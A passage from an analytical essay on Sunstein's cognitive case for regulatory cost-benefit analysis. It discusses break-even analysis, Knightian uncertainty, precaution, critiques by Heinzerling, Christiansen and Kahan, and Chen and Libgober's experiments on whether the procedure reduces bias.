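| Electronic readers for transport workers' identity cards | $26.5 million | $3.47 billion | 0.8 percentage points | 130.9 years |

The ammonium nitrate figure is based on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. When the government proposed the rule in 2011, the country had suffered one such attack in sixteen years. At that rate, even a rule that stopped every attack would not quite break even. But one attack is a poor guide to how often others will happen, and the government valued a statistical life at only $6 million. At $10 million per life, preventing one attack every 21 years would be enough. The break-even requirement for the card readers is much easier to meet.

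Sunstein thinks agencies should use break-even analysis whenever they can't fully quantify the benefits of a rule. He considers it most useful when they can set a minimum or maximum for those benefits. A 2012 rule against rape in prisons cost about $470 million a year, and the Justice Department calculated that it would break even by preventing 1,671 people a year from becoming victims, less than 1% of the total. Sunstein broadly approved, but he said the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. When an agency can't set a minimum or maximum, he suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has a price. For example, preventing a nonfatal injury should be worth less than preventing a death. If that fails too, the agency can state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile, so that others can challenge them.

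He concedes that an agency in this last position may be acting on little more than a hunch. In one of his examples, a rule to prevent a financial crisis costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and a crisis would cost between $150 billion and $3 trillion. To break even, the rule must reduce the probability of a crisis by 3.3 percentage points if it has the highest cost and the crisis is the smallest, but by only 0.01 of a percentage point if it has the lowest cost and the crisis is the largest. The calculation is of little help to regulators who have no idea which figures are right.

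The choice of units can also mislead by making a substantial amount sound trivial. For one part of a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the Justice Department calculated that users would have to value the improvement at about $2.20 a visit. Sunstein points out that $2 a visit comes to $1,200 a year for an employee who makes 600 visits.

### Guesses, and the biases behind them

Masur and Posner call the break-even calculation "idle". An agency that issues the $200 million rule must believe that it will cut the probability by at least one percentage point, so they want the agency to publish its best estimate and say how confident it is. They imagine an official who suspects that a little-studied substance causes cancer. It has caused cancer in rats, and workers complain of headaches. When pressed, she guesses that 1% of the 100 exposed workers will die of cancer and that half of them will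 have ten headaches each, which they would pay $20 apiece to avoid. At $6 million per death,

benefit of protecting the workers = 100 × 1% × $6 million + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000.

Masks for the workers would cost $1 million, so the rule passes the cost-benefit test. Her guess could be badly wrong, but Masur and Posner argue that assuming a benefit of zero would be even more arbitrary, since it ignores everything she knows. The agency would later check the guess against new evidence and revise the rule if necessary. They admit that officials might choose numbers to suit their politics, but think this is easier to expose in a published guess than in a vague appeal to unquantified benefits.

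This is good advice for a hazard like the one in their example, because researchers can follow the workers and count the cancers. It is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose a rule is meant to cut the yearly probability of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the rule works and 82% if it does nothing. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the rule should therefore be only about 53% confident after ten years without a disaster. The break-even figure can also be useful when officials disagree about probabilities. If one official thinks the rule will cut the probability by two percentage points and another thinks five, they can agree to issue it without settling their dispute, because both estimates exceed the break-even figure of one percentage point.

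Farber (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Breaking Bad?* that an agency that can't estimate a risk may be just as bad at setting a minimum or maximum for it. He argues that officials are prone to optimism and groupthink, and that years without an accident can persuade them that one will never happen. His examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. The biases that Sunstein wants cost-benefit analysis to correct could therefore also affect the break-even judgement.

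Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefits will probably exceed the break-even point. If the $200 million rule has a 90% chance of preventing $50 million of harm and a 10% chance of preventing $5 billion, it will probably fail to cover its cost, yet its expected benefit is $545 million. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert effort from measuring the benefits.

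### Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people can name the possible outcomes but can't responsibly give them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn that contains 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000. He thinks regulators may face something similar early in a pandemic or when a technology is new, and suggests that artificial intelligence may be such a case.

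The uncertainty is often bounded, meaning that people know the range of possible values but not which are more likely. Break-even analysis can still work in such cases. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should issue it. But if a technology's harms and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, break-even analysis can't settle whether to allow it.

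One proposed solution is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the answer also depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two outcomes, "disaster" and "no disaster", the probability of disaster is 50%. Splitting "no disaster" into "minor accident" and "no accident" lowers it to 33% without any new evidence.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argued that people's choices show what probabilities they assign, even if they never state them. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers. That doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that a number inferred from a choice is not evidence about the world. Still, a regulator has to choose. One who rejects the $200 million rule because its effect is unknown is acting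 as if that effect were less than one percentage point. Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually give at least a rough range.

### Maximin and precaution

If probabilities are unavailable, a regulator could look only at the outcomes. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second, and most people who had no idea of the odds would probably agree.

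Gardiner's argument builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept an outcome that the other options might bring. Gardiner uses these conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. He adds that the threat must be realistic, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe.

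Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe. Sunstein considers these versions incoherent because precautions create risks too. For instance, in an example quoted in the Cato Institute's review, restricting nuclear power may lead a country to burn more fossil fuels. A principle that forbids anything not shown to be safe would then forbid both nuclear plants and restrictions on them.

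Sunstein takes Gardiner's version more seriously. Critics say that maximin makes sense only for someone with an unlimited dislike of risk, who would give up a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes a known probability, and maximin is meant for cases without one. He worries more that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, since people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they can do so by giving up almost nothing they care about. Actual precautions are usually expensive. Gardiner thought the world could manage the cost of stabilising greenhouse gas emissions, but Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst case would mean much higher energy prices and more poverty.

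In the 2024 paper, Sunstein identifies three situations in which eliminating the worst case can go wrong:

1. **It imposes high costs and risks.** A society might face twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty serious hazards that are quite likely. If it spends everything on the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the hazards, even those with a 90% chance of occurring.
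2. **It eliminates large benefits, or even "miracles".** Suppose a new technology could bring a net gain of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, although the possible loss is small beside the possible gain. Sunstein also mentions genetically modified crops, which could provide cheap nutrition for very poor people.
3. **It creates uncertain risks of its own.** If restricting nuclear power could lead to a climate catastrophe, the restriction also has a terrible worst case, and nobody may know which catastrophe is more likely.

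These are good reasons to reject maximin as a general rule, but they don't rule it out when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and avoiding it wouldn't sacrifice much. Officials can often judge this without probabilities by comparing the sizes of the gains and losses. This comparison is a rough form of cost-benefit analysis, so precaution and cost-benefit analysis can support the same decision in these cases.

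### When harm is irreversible

The case for precaution is strongest when a harm is permanent and waiting would reveal more about it. Suppose a company wants to release an engineered insect that eats crop pests, and nobody could recall it. If it is safe, it will bring $100 million of benefits, or $90 million if the company waits a year for trials that would settle the question. If it is harmful, releasing it will do $120 million of damage. With a 40% chance of harm,

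release now = 0.6 × $100 million − 0.4 × $120 million = $12 million

wait for the trials = 0.6 × $90 million = $54 million.

Immediate release passes a cost-benefit test when compared with never releasing the insect, but waiting is much better. If the company could recall a harmful insect after only $10 million of damage, immediate release would be worth $56 million, slightly more than waiting.

The argument works without an exact probability. Waiting costs $10 million if the insect is safe and saves $120 million if it isn't, so waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above about 8%. If the damage could reach $12 billion, a chance of 1 in 1,200 would be enough. In that case, an official who can't say whether the probability is 1% or 30% can still conclude that the release should wait.

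But a large enough imagined harm could justify waiting for almost anything, so Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic. Judging whether it is realistic still requires a rough estimate of probability. The trials must also be informative, or the delay only postpones the benefits.

Waiting to regulate differs from waiting to release the insect because the harm may continue in the meantime. Sunstein cites OMB's advice that agencies short of data might defer a decision, and its warning that delay has costs. Agencies often also lack the information that would show whether to wait. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", even if some of those measures later prove unnecessary.

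Precautions, too, can be hard to reverse. A country that shuts down an industry may lose the engineers and suppliers needed to restart it. A temporary ban with a fixed review date avoids some of that loss, if someone does the research before then.

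## Mistakes about facts and disagreements about value

Even when officials know the probabilities, the public may reject the experts' advice. Suppose a waste dump will kill one person, and residents want the government to spend $100 million on a clean-up. If they think the dump will kill a hundred people, they are mistaken about a fact. If they know it will kill one, but think nobody should have to live beside a company's toxic waste, they disagree with the experts about values. Sunstein's cognitive argument supports correcting the factual mistake, but not overruling residents who have their facts right.

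It is often hard to tell whether a demand for regulation comes from a mistake about facts or a disagreement about value. Much of Sunstein's evidence that regulation goes wrong comes from two tables, one on the cost of saving lives and one on how the public and experts rank hazards. The tables show that people and governments depart from what an expert would advise, but not why they do.

### The cost of saving a life

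Sunstein's *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* reprints a government table that lists the cost per death prevented for about fifty American rules. These are a few of the entries, in 1990 dollars.

| Rule | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Ban on unvented space heaters | $0.1 million |
| Workplace limit on benzene (1987) | $8.9 million |
| Ban on asbestos (1989) | $110.7 million |
| Workplace limit on formaldehyde (1987) | $86.2 billion |
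| Listing of wood-preserving chemicals as hazardous waste | $5.7 trillion |

The last figure is nearly the size of the American economy in 1990, but nobody spent that much. A rule that costs $5.7 million and prevents a millionth of an expected death would produce the same figure. Sunstein took the table as a sign that the government could save many more lives for the same money, and that misjudged risks were part of the reason it didn't.

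Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, traced such figures to a 1986 article by John Morrall, an economist at OMB. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), she pointed out that some of the most expensive rules on his list had never taken effect. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' risk estimates with much lower ones. And he had discounted future deaths at 10% a year, which makes a large difference for cancers that take decades to develop. For a death prevented 30 years from now,

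1.10³⁰ ≈ 17.4,

so a rule that costs $6 million per death appears to cost about $105 million. At 3%, one of the rates in OMB's 2003 circular, it would appear to cost less than $15 million.

When Heinzerling removed the discounting and restored the agencies' own risk estimates, the cancer rules looked far cheaper and the range narrowed. Sunstein accepted that the table relied on disputed assumptions and left out every benefit except preventing deaths, but replied that large differences would remain under any reasonable assumptions.

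He is right about the extremes. Even if the wood-preserving figure included forty years of discounting at 10%, the cost without it would still be about $126 billion per death. But that rule was also supposed to keep toxic waste out of soil and groundwater, which a count of deaths leaves out. The figures in the middle of the table are much less secure. If the asbestos figure included thirty years of discounting, removing it would cut the cost from $111 million to about $6 million per death, which many analysts would consider worthwhile.

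The table also exaggerates how easily the government could move the money. Companies and their customers bear most of the cost of a rule. If EPA repealed the wood-preserving rule, they would keep the savings, and nobody would have to spend the money on safer space heaters.

### What the two rankings measured

Sunstein's other table, EPA's comparison of public and expert rankings from the late 1980s, shows some agreement as well as the disagreements he emphasises.

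| Hazard | Public's ranking | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Top five | Medium to low |
| Chemicals in the workplace | Top five | High |
| Industrial pollution of waterways | Top five | Low |
| Radioactive waste | Top five | Not ranked |
| Pesticides | Top ten | High |
| Indoor air pollution | Bottom five | High |
| Indoor radon | Bottom five | High |

The two groups answered slightly different questions. EPA's experts rated the danger remaining under existing controls, so a hazard could get a low rating because regulation was working. A member of the public who called industrial pollution serious might have meant that it would be serious without those controls. The missing rating for radioactive waste doesn't mean that the experts thought it was safe.

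The experts also looked at harm to the whole population, which can hide a large risk to a few people. Suppose a dump gives each of its 500 neighbours a 1-in-500 chance of a fatal cancer, while a household gas gives each of 100 million people a 1-in-1-million chance. The dump should kill about one person and the gas about 100. An expert who counts deaths will rank the gas as the bigger problem. Someone who thinks that no one should face a 1-in-500 risk for other people's benefit could rank the dump first without disputing either number.

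This explanation fits waste dumps better than radon. Probably few of the people who ranked radon near the bottom knew how many people it kills and decided that those deaths mattered less. The ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that people are ignorant about the hazards they neglect, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about the hazards they fear.

### Judging problems in isolation

Sunstein's argument that people are making errors is stronger when their own judgements conflict. He discusses an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues in which people considered a programme to protect dolphins from pollution, a programme to protect farm workers from skin cancer, or both. The dolphin programme drew larger offers of money when each person saw only one programme, but people who saw both offered more for the farm workers.

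People probably compare a problem with others of the same kind. Dolphins seem important among threatened animals, and skin cancer seems fairly minor among threats to health. When people see both programmes together, they also consider whether humans matter more than animals, and most believe that humans do. Sunstein argues that regulation has the same weakness because legislators and the public usually consider one hazard at a time. An analysis that compares several hazards could lead people to revise judgements they would reject on reflection.

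This argument is attractive because it doesn't require experts to impose their values on anyone. But the result depends on what the analyst chooses for comparison. A $20 million clean-up looks wasteful beside a vaccination programme and cheap beside a fighter aircraft. Sunstein later accepted that comparing options side by side can also mislead, because it can exaggerate a difference that would matter little in practice. A shopper comparing two televisions may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture, even though he would never notice the difference at home.

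### Rival rationality

Slovic and other psychologists think that ordinary people often have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Experts tend to count deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether the victims chose the risk and could control it, whether the risk is fair, whether it could kill many people at once, and how much dread it causes. Sunstein calls this view "rival rationality" because, on this view, the public weighs things that experts leave out. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards imposed on them.

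Sunstein accepts part of this. He thinks it reasonable to give extra weight to a painful death, or to a hazard that falls mainly on children or poor people. But he doubts that other factors would survive careful thought:

- **Voluntariness.** People call driving voluntary and the risk of a plane crash involuntary, although passengers choose to fly. A worker may choose a dangerous job because there is no other work in town. Sunstein thinks the real questions are whether people know about a risk and how much it would cost them to avoid it.
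- **Control.** A driver feels safer than a passenger on a plane because she is holding the steering wheel, but she can't control the drunk driver coming the other way. Her preference for being in control may be partly a mistake about how much safer it makes her.
- **Dread.** People may dread cancer because it often involves months of suffering, which is a good reason to spend more on preventing it. They may also dread a hazard because they greatly overestimate its probability.

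One way to test a factor is to give people the facts and see whether they still care about it. If drivers still want extra protection on planes after learning that flying is much safer, their preference doesn't depend on a mistaken belief that flying is more dangerous. Sunstein's reinterpretation of voluntariness is less convincing, because some people object to being put at risk without their consent even when the danger is easy to avoid. A woman whose neighbour fires a rifle over her garden has a complaint even if she could easily stay indoors.

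The size of a difference in spending matters too. An agency could respect people's dread of cancer by counting a cancer death as equal to two sudden deaths, and so spend up to $20 million to prevent one instead of $10 million. That would not explain why it spends $100 million per death prevented on one hazard and refuses to spend $1 million per death on another. To defend that gap, it would need a reason to treat one death as equal to a hundred others.

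### Putting a price on moral concern

Sunstein has also tried to include people's values in cost-benefit analysis instead of filtering them out. Posner and Sunstein (2020) argue that people lose welfare when others violate their moral values, and that agencies should measure the loss by asking what people would pay to prevent it. If 10 million people would each pay $5 to end a cruel way of raising animals, the analysis would include a benefit of $50 million.

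This would include some concerns that analysts now leave out, but would not settle whether those concerns are justified. Posner and Sunstein themselves say that preventing distress to people who hold a moral value is not the main reason to protect it. If the objectors lost half their income, they might offer only $2 each, and the benefit would fall to $20 million although the animals suffered just as much. A person who thinks the cruelty is wrong would not see the lower figure as a reason to care less about it.

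### Christiansen's two arguments

Christiansen (2018), in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argued that Sunstein's defence combines two arguments that support different parts of the procedure. Andreas Christiansen, a philosopher, thinks that one is sound and the other is not. The sound one supports analysing the effects of a rule:

1. People have false beliefs about the size of risks and overlook some of the costs of regulation.
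2. Governments should not base regulation on such errors.
3. Listing and quantifying the effects corrects them.
4. Agencies should therefore list and quantify the effects.

This argument is hard to reject on moral grounds. Even someone who cares only about fairness needs to know how many people a hazard harms and who they are. The argument is doubtful when nobody has good data, because its third premise then fails. It also concerns only facts and gives no reason to convert deaths into money.

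Sunstein also wants agencies to express different effects on one scale and give them prices. The argument for doing so runs:

1. Regulations imply very different values for preventing a death.
2. These differences are a cognitive error.
3. Putting everything on one scale, with a consistent price for each effect, would correct the error.
4. Agencies should therefore price the effects.

Christiansen rejects the second premise. He considers two standards by which valuing lives differently in different settings might be an error, and argues that it violates neither.

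One standard is instrumental rationality, which requires people to choose effective means to their ends. If a government's only aim were to save as many lives as possible, it would be irrational to spend $50 million preventing one death when the same money could prevent fifty. But governments have other aims, such as protecting workers from careless employers or sparing people a painful death. An official who spends more per death prevented may be pursuing these aims effectively.

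The other standard is the duty to treat like cases alike. It is wrong to protect one person and abandon another when they do not differ in any relevant way. But a miner who has little choice about his work may differ in a morally relevant way from a climber who seeks out danger. If so, spending more to protect the miner is consistent with the duty.

### A hard pair of cases

Christiansen's position is easy to accept in the case of miners and climbers, but harder when the same people face both hazards. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has $50 million to spend, or $500 per resident. An industrial solvent is contaminating the tap water, and radon is seeping into the houses. Both hazards cause fatal cancers, and the residents chose neither.

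| Programme | Deaths prevented | Reduction in each resident's risk | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the solvent | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $50 million |
| Reduce the radon | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | $1 million |

The town council removes the solvent. It might explain that the radon is natural but a company put the solvent in the water, and that a town should not tolerate such a wrong. This is a moral difference, so Christiansen could say that the council has not treated like cases differently. But the radon programme would reduce every resident's risk of death fifty times as much for the same money. To prefer the council's choice, the residents would have to care an extraordinary amount about untainted water. They might, but it is more likely that they have never seen the table.

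The case changes if only one poor neighbourhood drinks the contaminated water and the company has to pay for the clean-up. Cancelling the clean-up would leave those residents exposed without giving anyone else $50 million to spend on radon. Valuing the deaths differently is much easier to defend here, even though the cost per death prevented is the same.

Sunstein's best reply to Christiansen is that a large difference in spending per death is a sign of possible error, though not proof. Agencies could start by giving every death the same value and depart from that only when they can state a reason. The council could say that it gives extra weight to deaths caused by pollution, but it would have to defend a weight of fifty. Christiansen's argument is compatible with such a rule because it shows only that different values can be rational, not that the values agencies use are rational.

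The philosopher Jonathan Wolff defends cost-benefit analysis in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism*. He says that without a formal method, officials may decide inconsistently, and nobody can easily detect their prejudices. A published calculation gives critics something definite to check. This defence is strongest where officials make hundreds of routine decisions, because the public can't examine each one from the beginning.

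This reply doesn't fully justify pricing, because the cost per death prevented is enough to criticise the council's choice. A price becomes useful when the effects differ, such as when one programme prevents deaths and another prevents blindness, or when the council has to decide whether either programme is worth a tax increase. The council could also make those decisions by discussing the options directly, but it would be harder to check whether it was consistent.

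### Values inside the numbers

Pricing can also make value judgements harder to see. *Cass Sunstein’s Cost-Benefit Lite* uses against Sunstein his own study of EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water, which found that reasonable people could put the benefits as low as $13 million or as high as $3.4 billion. The low figure was far below the cost of the rule and the high figure far above it. Sinden argues that a procedure that gives such a wide range of answers can't make government more rational, and that it favours whoever can hire the best-qualified economists. Most citizens will also find it hard to see which assumptions decide the result.

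Wolff gives a similar example from British debates about gambling, where published estimates of the yearly cost of one problem gambler ranged from £373 to £35,300. He suspects that people usually choose such figures to support policies they already favour.

If the arsenic analysis reports the whole range and explains what produces it, readers learn that the decision depends on unsettled science and on judgements such as how much weight to give a future death. If it reports only one total, Sinden's complaint is justified and most of the accountability that Wolff values is lost.

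Sinden prefers simpler standards that consider costs without pricing lives, such as requiring companies to reduce pollution as far as is feasible. A feasibility standard avoids much of the argument over numbers. But the council could not use it to choose between the solvent and radon programmes, because both are feasible.

### Cultural worldviews

Sunstein's distinction between facts and values works only if regulators can separate them. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a long review of one of Sunstein's books, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people's values largely determine which facts they believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wrote in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), a post on the blog Balkinization, that Sunstein treats people as "irrational weighers", who try to compare the costs and benefits of a risk but do it badly. Kahan and his colleagues see them as cultural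 evaluators, who react to what an activity means for the kind of society they want.

The theory of cultural cognition describes people's worldviews on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, a preference for clear ranks and authority, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, a preference for leaving things to markets and personal choice, to communitarianism, a preference for collective solutions. These worldviews can shape beliefs about pollution even in people who know little about chemistry. A hierarchical individualist tends to see pollution rules as an attack on business and its leaders, and so to believe that pollution is fairly harmless. An egalitarian who thinks industry creates unjust inequality tends to believe that pollution is dangerous.

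Some patterns of opinion fit this account well. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, cite a 2016 survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans in the United States accepted that human activity was warming the planet. People who reject this claim are also likely to oppose gun control and to think nuclear power safe. Their views on nuclear power tend to be closer to those of scientists than their opponents' views are, yet they should disagree with scientists about everything if the cause were simply that they relied more on mental shortcuts.

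Christiansen and Hallsson describe an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability helps. Participants saw the results of an invented skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number, although patients did better without it. Fewer than half of the participants interpreted the results correctly, and those who were better with numbers were more likely to be right, whatever their worldview.

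Other participants saw results on whether a gun law had reduced crime. When the correct answer was that crime had fallen, liberals often found it, and the most numerate liberals found it far more often than the rest. Conservatives rarely found it, and numeracy did not help them. When the correct answer was that crime had risen, the pattern reversed. Numerate people seem to have accepted the obvious answer when it suited them and worked through the figures carefully when it did not.

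It can be reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Someone who has read ten good studies showing that gun laws work has reason to distrust an eleventh that finds the opposite. But the participants only had to say what the invented results showed, and many got that wrong.

The finding makes Sunstein's remedy look harder to apply. He expects people to agree with experts more often if they think more carefully, but on some divisive subjects, including climate change and fracking, the most reflective people are the most divided. Christiansen and Hallsson point out, however, that many risks are not culturally divisive. Americans do not split this way over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones, and on such subjects people with more scientific knowledge agree with experts more often. Cultural cognition therefore seems to be an important exception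 to Sunstein's account rather than a replacement for it.

### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein replied in 2006 that cultural cognition is largely a form of bounded rationality, by which he meant the limits on how well people reason. People with little information trust those who share their values, and like-minded people push each other to extremes. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Ten years later, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* acknowledged that his classification had become orthodox among researchers on decision-making.

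Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy does not allow officials simply to dismiss public perceptions in this way. But Christiansen and Hallsson report that Kahan and Slovic also conceded they had overstated their case if they seemed to demand respect for every culturally based belief, however wrong.

The dispute over classification matters less than it appears to, because a belief about how many people a chemical kills is true or false whether it comes from a vivid news story or from a person's worldview. Christiansen and Hallsson raise a more useful question, which is what people would want if they believed the facts. Suppose an egalitarian supports a ban on a chemical because she thinks it causes cancer. If she would drop her support once she learned that it is harmless, ignoring her current demand doesn't override her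 values. If she would still want the ban, she must have another reason, such as a general dislike of industry, which is a weak basis for restricting a harmless product. The same test applies to a hierarchical individualist who would oppose a limit even after accepting that the chemical kills people.

The test is less decisive when people have merely exaggerated a real danger. Someone who learns that a chemical kills five people a year, not fifty, may still want a ban because he values health much more than profits. Correcting his number does not settle this ordinary disagreement about values.

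### The populist objection

A simpler complaint is that a democratic government should do what its citizens want, even if economists think they are wrong. Sunstein calls this the populist objection. He answers that democracy means more than obeying whatever people demand at the moment. Citizens want rules because they expect certain results, such as fewer deaths, and a government that knows a rule will not produce those results does not serve them by issuing it. He also says cost-benefit analysis should inform officials without binding them. If they learn what a rule will cost and achieve and still think it worthwhile, they can issue it and explain why.

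The answer works well against demands that depend on a clear mistake. It is weaker when officials have to work out what people would want if they knew the facts, because no one can observe those preferences. Sunstein's method combines scientific estimates of risk with what people will pay to reduce it. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that the result represents what people value. Analysts often infer what people will pay from wages in dangerous jobs, then apply the figures to very different hazards. The figures can also contain the biases that Sunstein wants to remove, since a worker who underestimates a danger will accept too little extra pay for it. Some people refuse to answer surveys about what they would pay, or name an absurd amount, because they object to putting a price on what the survey asks about. Analysts usually discard those responses, which excludes the views of people who reject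 the method.

Officials therefore face what Christiansen and Hallsson call the responsiveness dilemma. They give too much weight to false beliefs if they follow public demands, and too little weight to people's values if they follow cost-benefit analysis. Kahan and his colleagues recommended bringing citizens with different worldviews together, giving them the evidence and letting them discuss it before they decide. This is one way to reduce the problem, but few governments could do it for every rule. Wolff thinks deliberation suits major national questions and local ones, such as a new traffic scheme, better than the many mid-level decisions that officials make.

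In Balkinization, Kahan suggested a different defence of Sunstein that doesn't depend on the public being irrational. If a debate about pollution is partly a contest over whose way of life the law endorses, technical language about costs and benefits may keep the losing side from feeling that the government has condemned its values. This could help people with opposed worldviews accept the same rule. But this approach works only while both sides regard the calculation as fairly neutral. EPA's decision in 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air shows that the calculation can become the subject of a political dispute.

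## Whether the procedure reduces bias: the evidence

Sunstein's third premise is that cost-benefit analysis corrects errors in thinking about risk. He supported it with cases such as leaded petrol, where an analysis came before a good decision, but these can't show what officials would have decided without one. Finding that out requires an experiment in which some people do the analysis before choosing and others don't. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, looked through 422 publications that cited Sunstein's article and found no test of the claim, so they ran three experiments.

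### Three experiments on citizens

The participants were Americans recruited to match the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each read about a policy problem. Before choosing a policy, some did a short cost-benefit analysis, some explained their view in a few sentences, some did both and some did neither. Explaining a view is a natural comparison because American agencies have had to give reasons for their rules since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

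One experiment tested party loyalty. It gave 4,679 Democrats and Republicans a highway bill that would cost $15 billion and shorten 10 billion trips by 30 minutes each. Half read that their own party supported the bill, and half that the other party did. The people who did an analysis said what they would pay to save 30 minutes on one trip, multiplied this by 10 billion and subtracted the cost. Someone who answered $2 would get

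$2 × 10 billion − $15 billion = $5 billion.

The instructions told participants that they could ignore the result. Without an analysis, support for the bill was 29.7 percentage points higher when the bill came from a person's own party, and this gap fell to 18.8 points with an analysis. Giving reasons made almost no difference. A busy voter may reasonably trust politicians who share her aims, so the smaller gap means that people relied less on the party label, but not necessarily that they chose better.

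Another experiment, with 1,975 people, used a problem of Tversky and Kahneman's. In the original, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. But when researchers describe the same outcomes as deaths, so that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, most choose the gamble, an effect called gain-loss framing. Chen and Libgober found that describing the outcomes as deaths made people 28.3 points more likely to gamble. Cost-benefit analysis reduced this effect by 9.5 points. Giving reasons reduced it by 4.4 points, which could easily be chance.

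The last experiment tested scope insensitivity, the failure to respond to the size of a benefit. In it, 1,171 people considered an expansion of crop insurance that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. Support was only 0.2 points higher for the larger number. Giving reasons widened the difference by 10.1 points, a borderline result that reached the usual standard of statistical significance only after adjusting for people's backgrounds. Cost-benefit analysis widened it by 5.3 points, which was well within the range of chance. It is also hard to say how large the difference should be, because a person who thinks 500 jobs are worth the money can sensibly support both versions.

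### Using both procedures

Those figures for each procedure combine people who used it alone with people who used both. The results differ when the two groups are separated, especially for framing.

| What Chen and Libgober measured, in percentage points | Neither procedure | More effective procedure alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra support for a bill from one's own party | 30.4 | 18.1 (analysis) | 19.8 |
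| Extra willingness to gamble when outcomes are deaths | 26.8 | 24.8 (analysis) | 12.9 |
| Extra support for five times as many jobs | −5.0 | 5.9 (reasons) | 10.8 |

Cost-benefit analysis alone reduced the framing effect by only 2 points, and giving reasons alone increased it by 3.7. Together they cut it by about half. The experiment doesn't show why they worked so much better together, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

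Chen and Libgober argue that a government that already requires reasons shouldn't generally expect cost-benefit analysis to do much more. Their results are more favorable to the analysis than this suggests. Among people who gave reasons, adding an analysis reduced the framing effect from 30.5 points to 12.9. Giving reasons did not reduce party loyalty, so any improvement there had to come from the analysis. The gain from adding the analysis was small enough to dismiss as chance only in the jobs experiment. But neither procedure came close to eliminating party loyalty or framing effects.

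### When the sums were wrong

Many participants made arithmetic errors. Someone who valued one job at $10,000 should have valued 500 jobs at $5 million, but some wrote $500 million or just "a lot". Yet inconsistent analyses reduced the effects of party loyalty and framing at least as much as consistent ones. The arithmetic seemed to matter only in the jobs experiment. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that thinking about costs and benefits can reduce some biases even when the resulting estimate is unusable.

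Chen and Libgober suggest that most of the benefit may come from listing and quantifying effects, while most of the expense and controversy comes from pricing and comparing them. They didn't test the steps separately, but if they are right, a government could get part of the benefit from a much simpler exercise that only lists and quantifies effects. A wrong analysis does more damage in an agency than in a survey, because officials may publish the figure and rely on it.

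The timing of the analysis may matter more than its accuracy. Chen and Libgober had everyone do the cost-benefit exercise, to stop people from dropping out of the more demanding groups, but some did it only after choosing. They therefore measured the effect of doing the exercise before a decision instead of afterwards. An agency that chooses a rule and then analyses it, as critics say many do, can't expect the same improvement.

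The precaution against dropouts worked well in the framing experiment, but in the other two, people who had to do both tasks were still more likely to drop out. Chen and Libgober repeated the calculations with everyone who had made a choice, including those who later dropped out, and got similar results.

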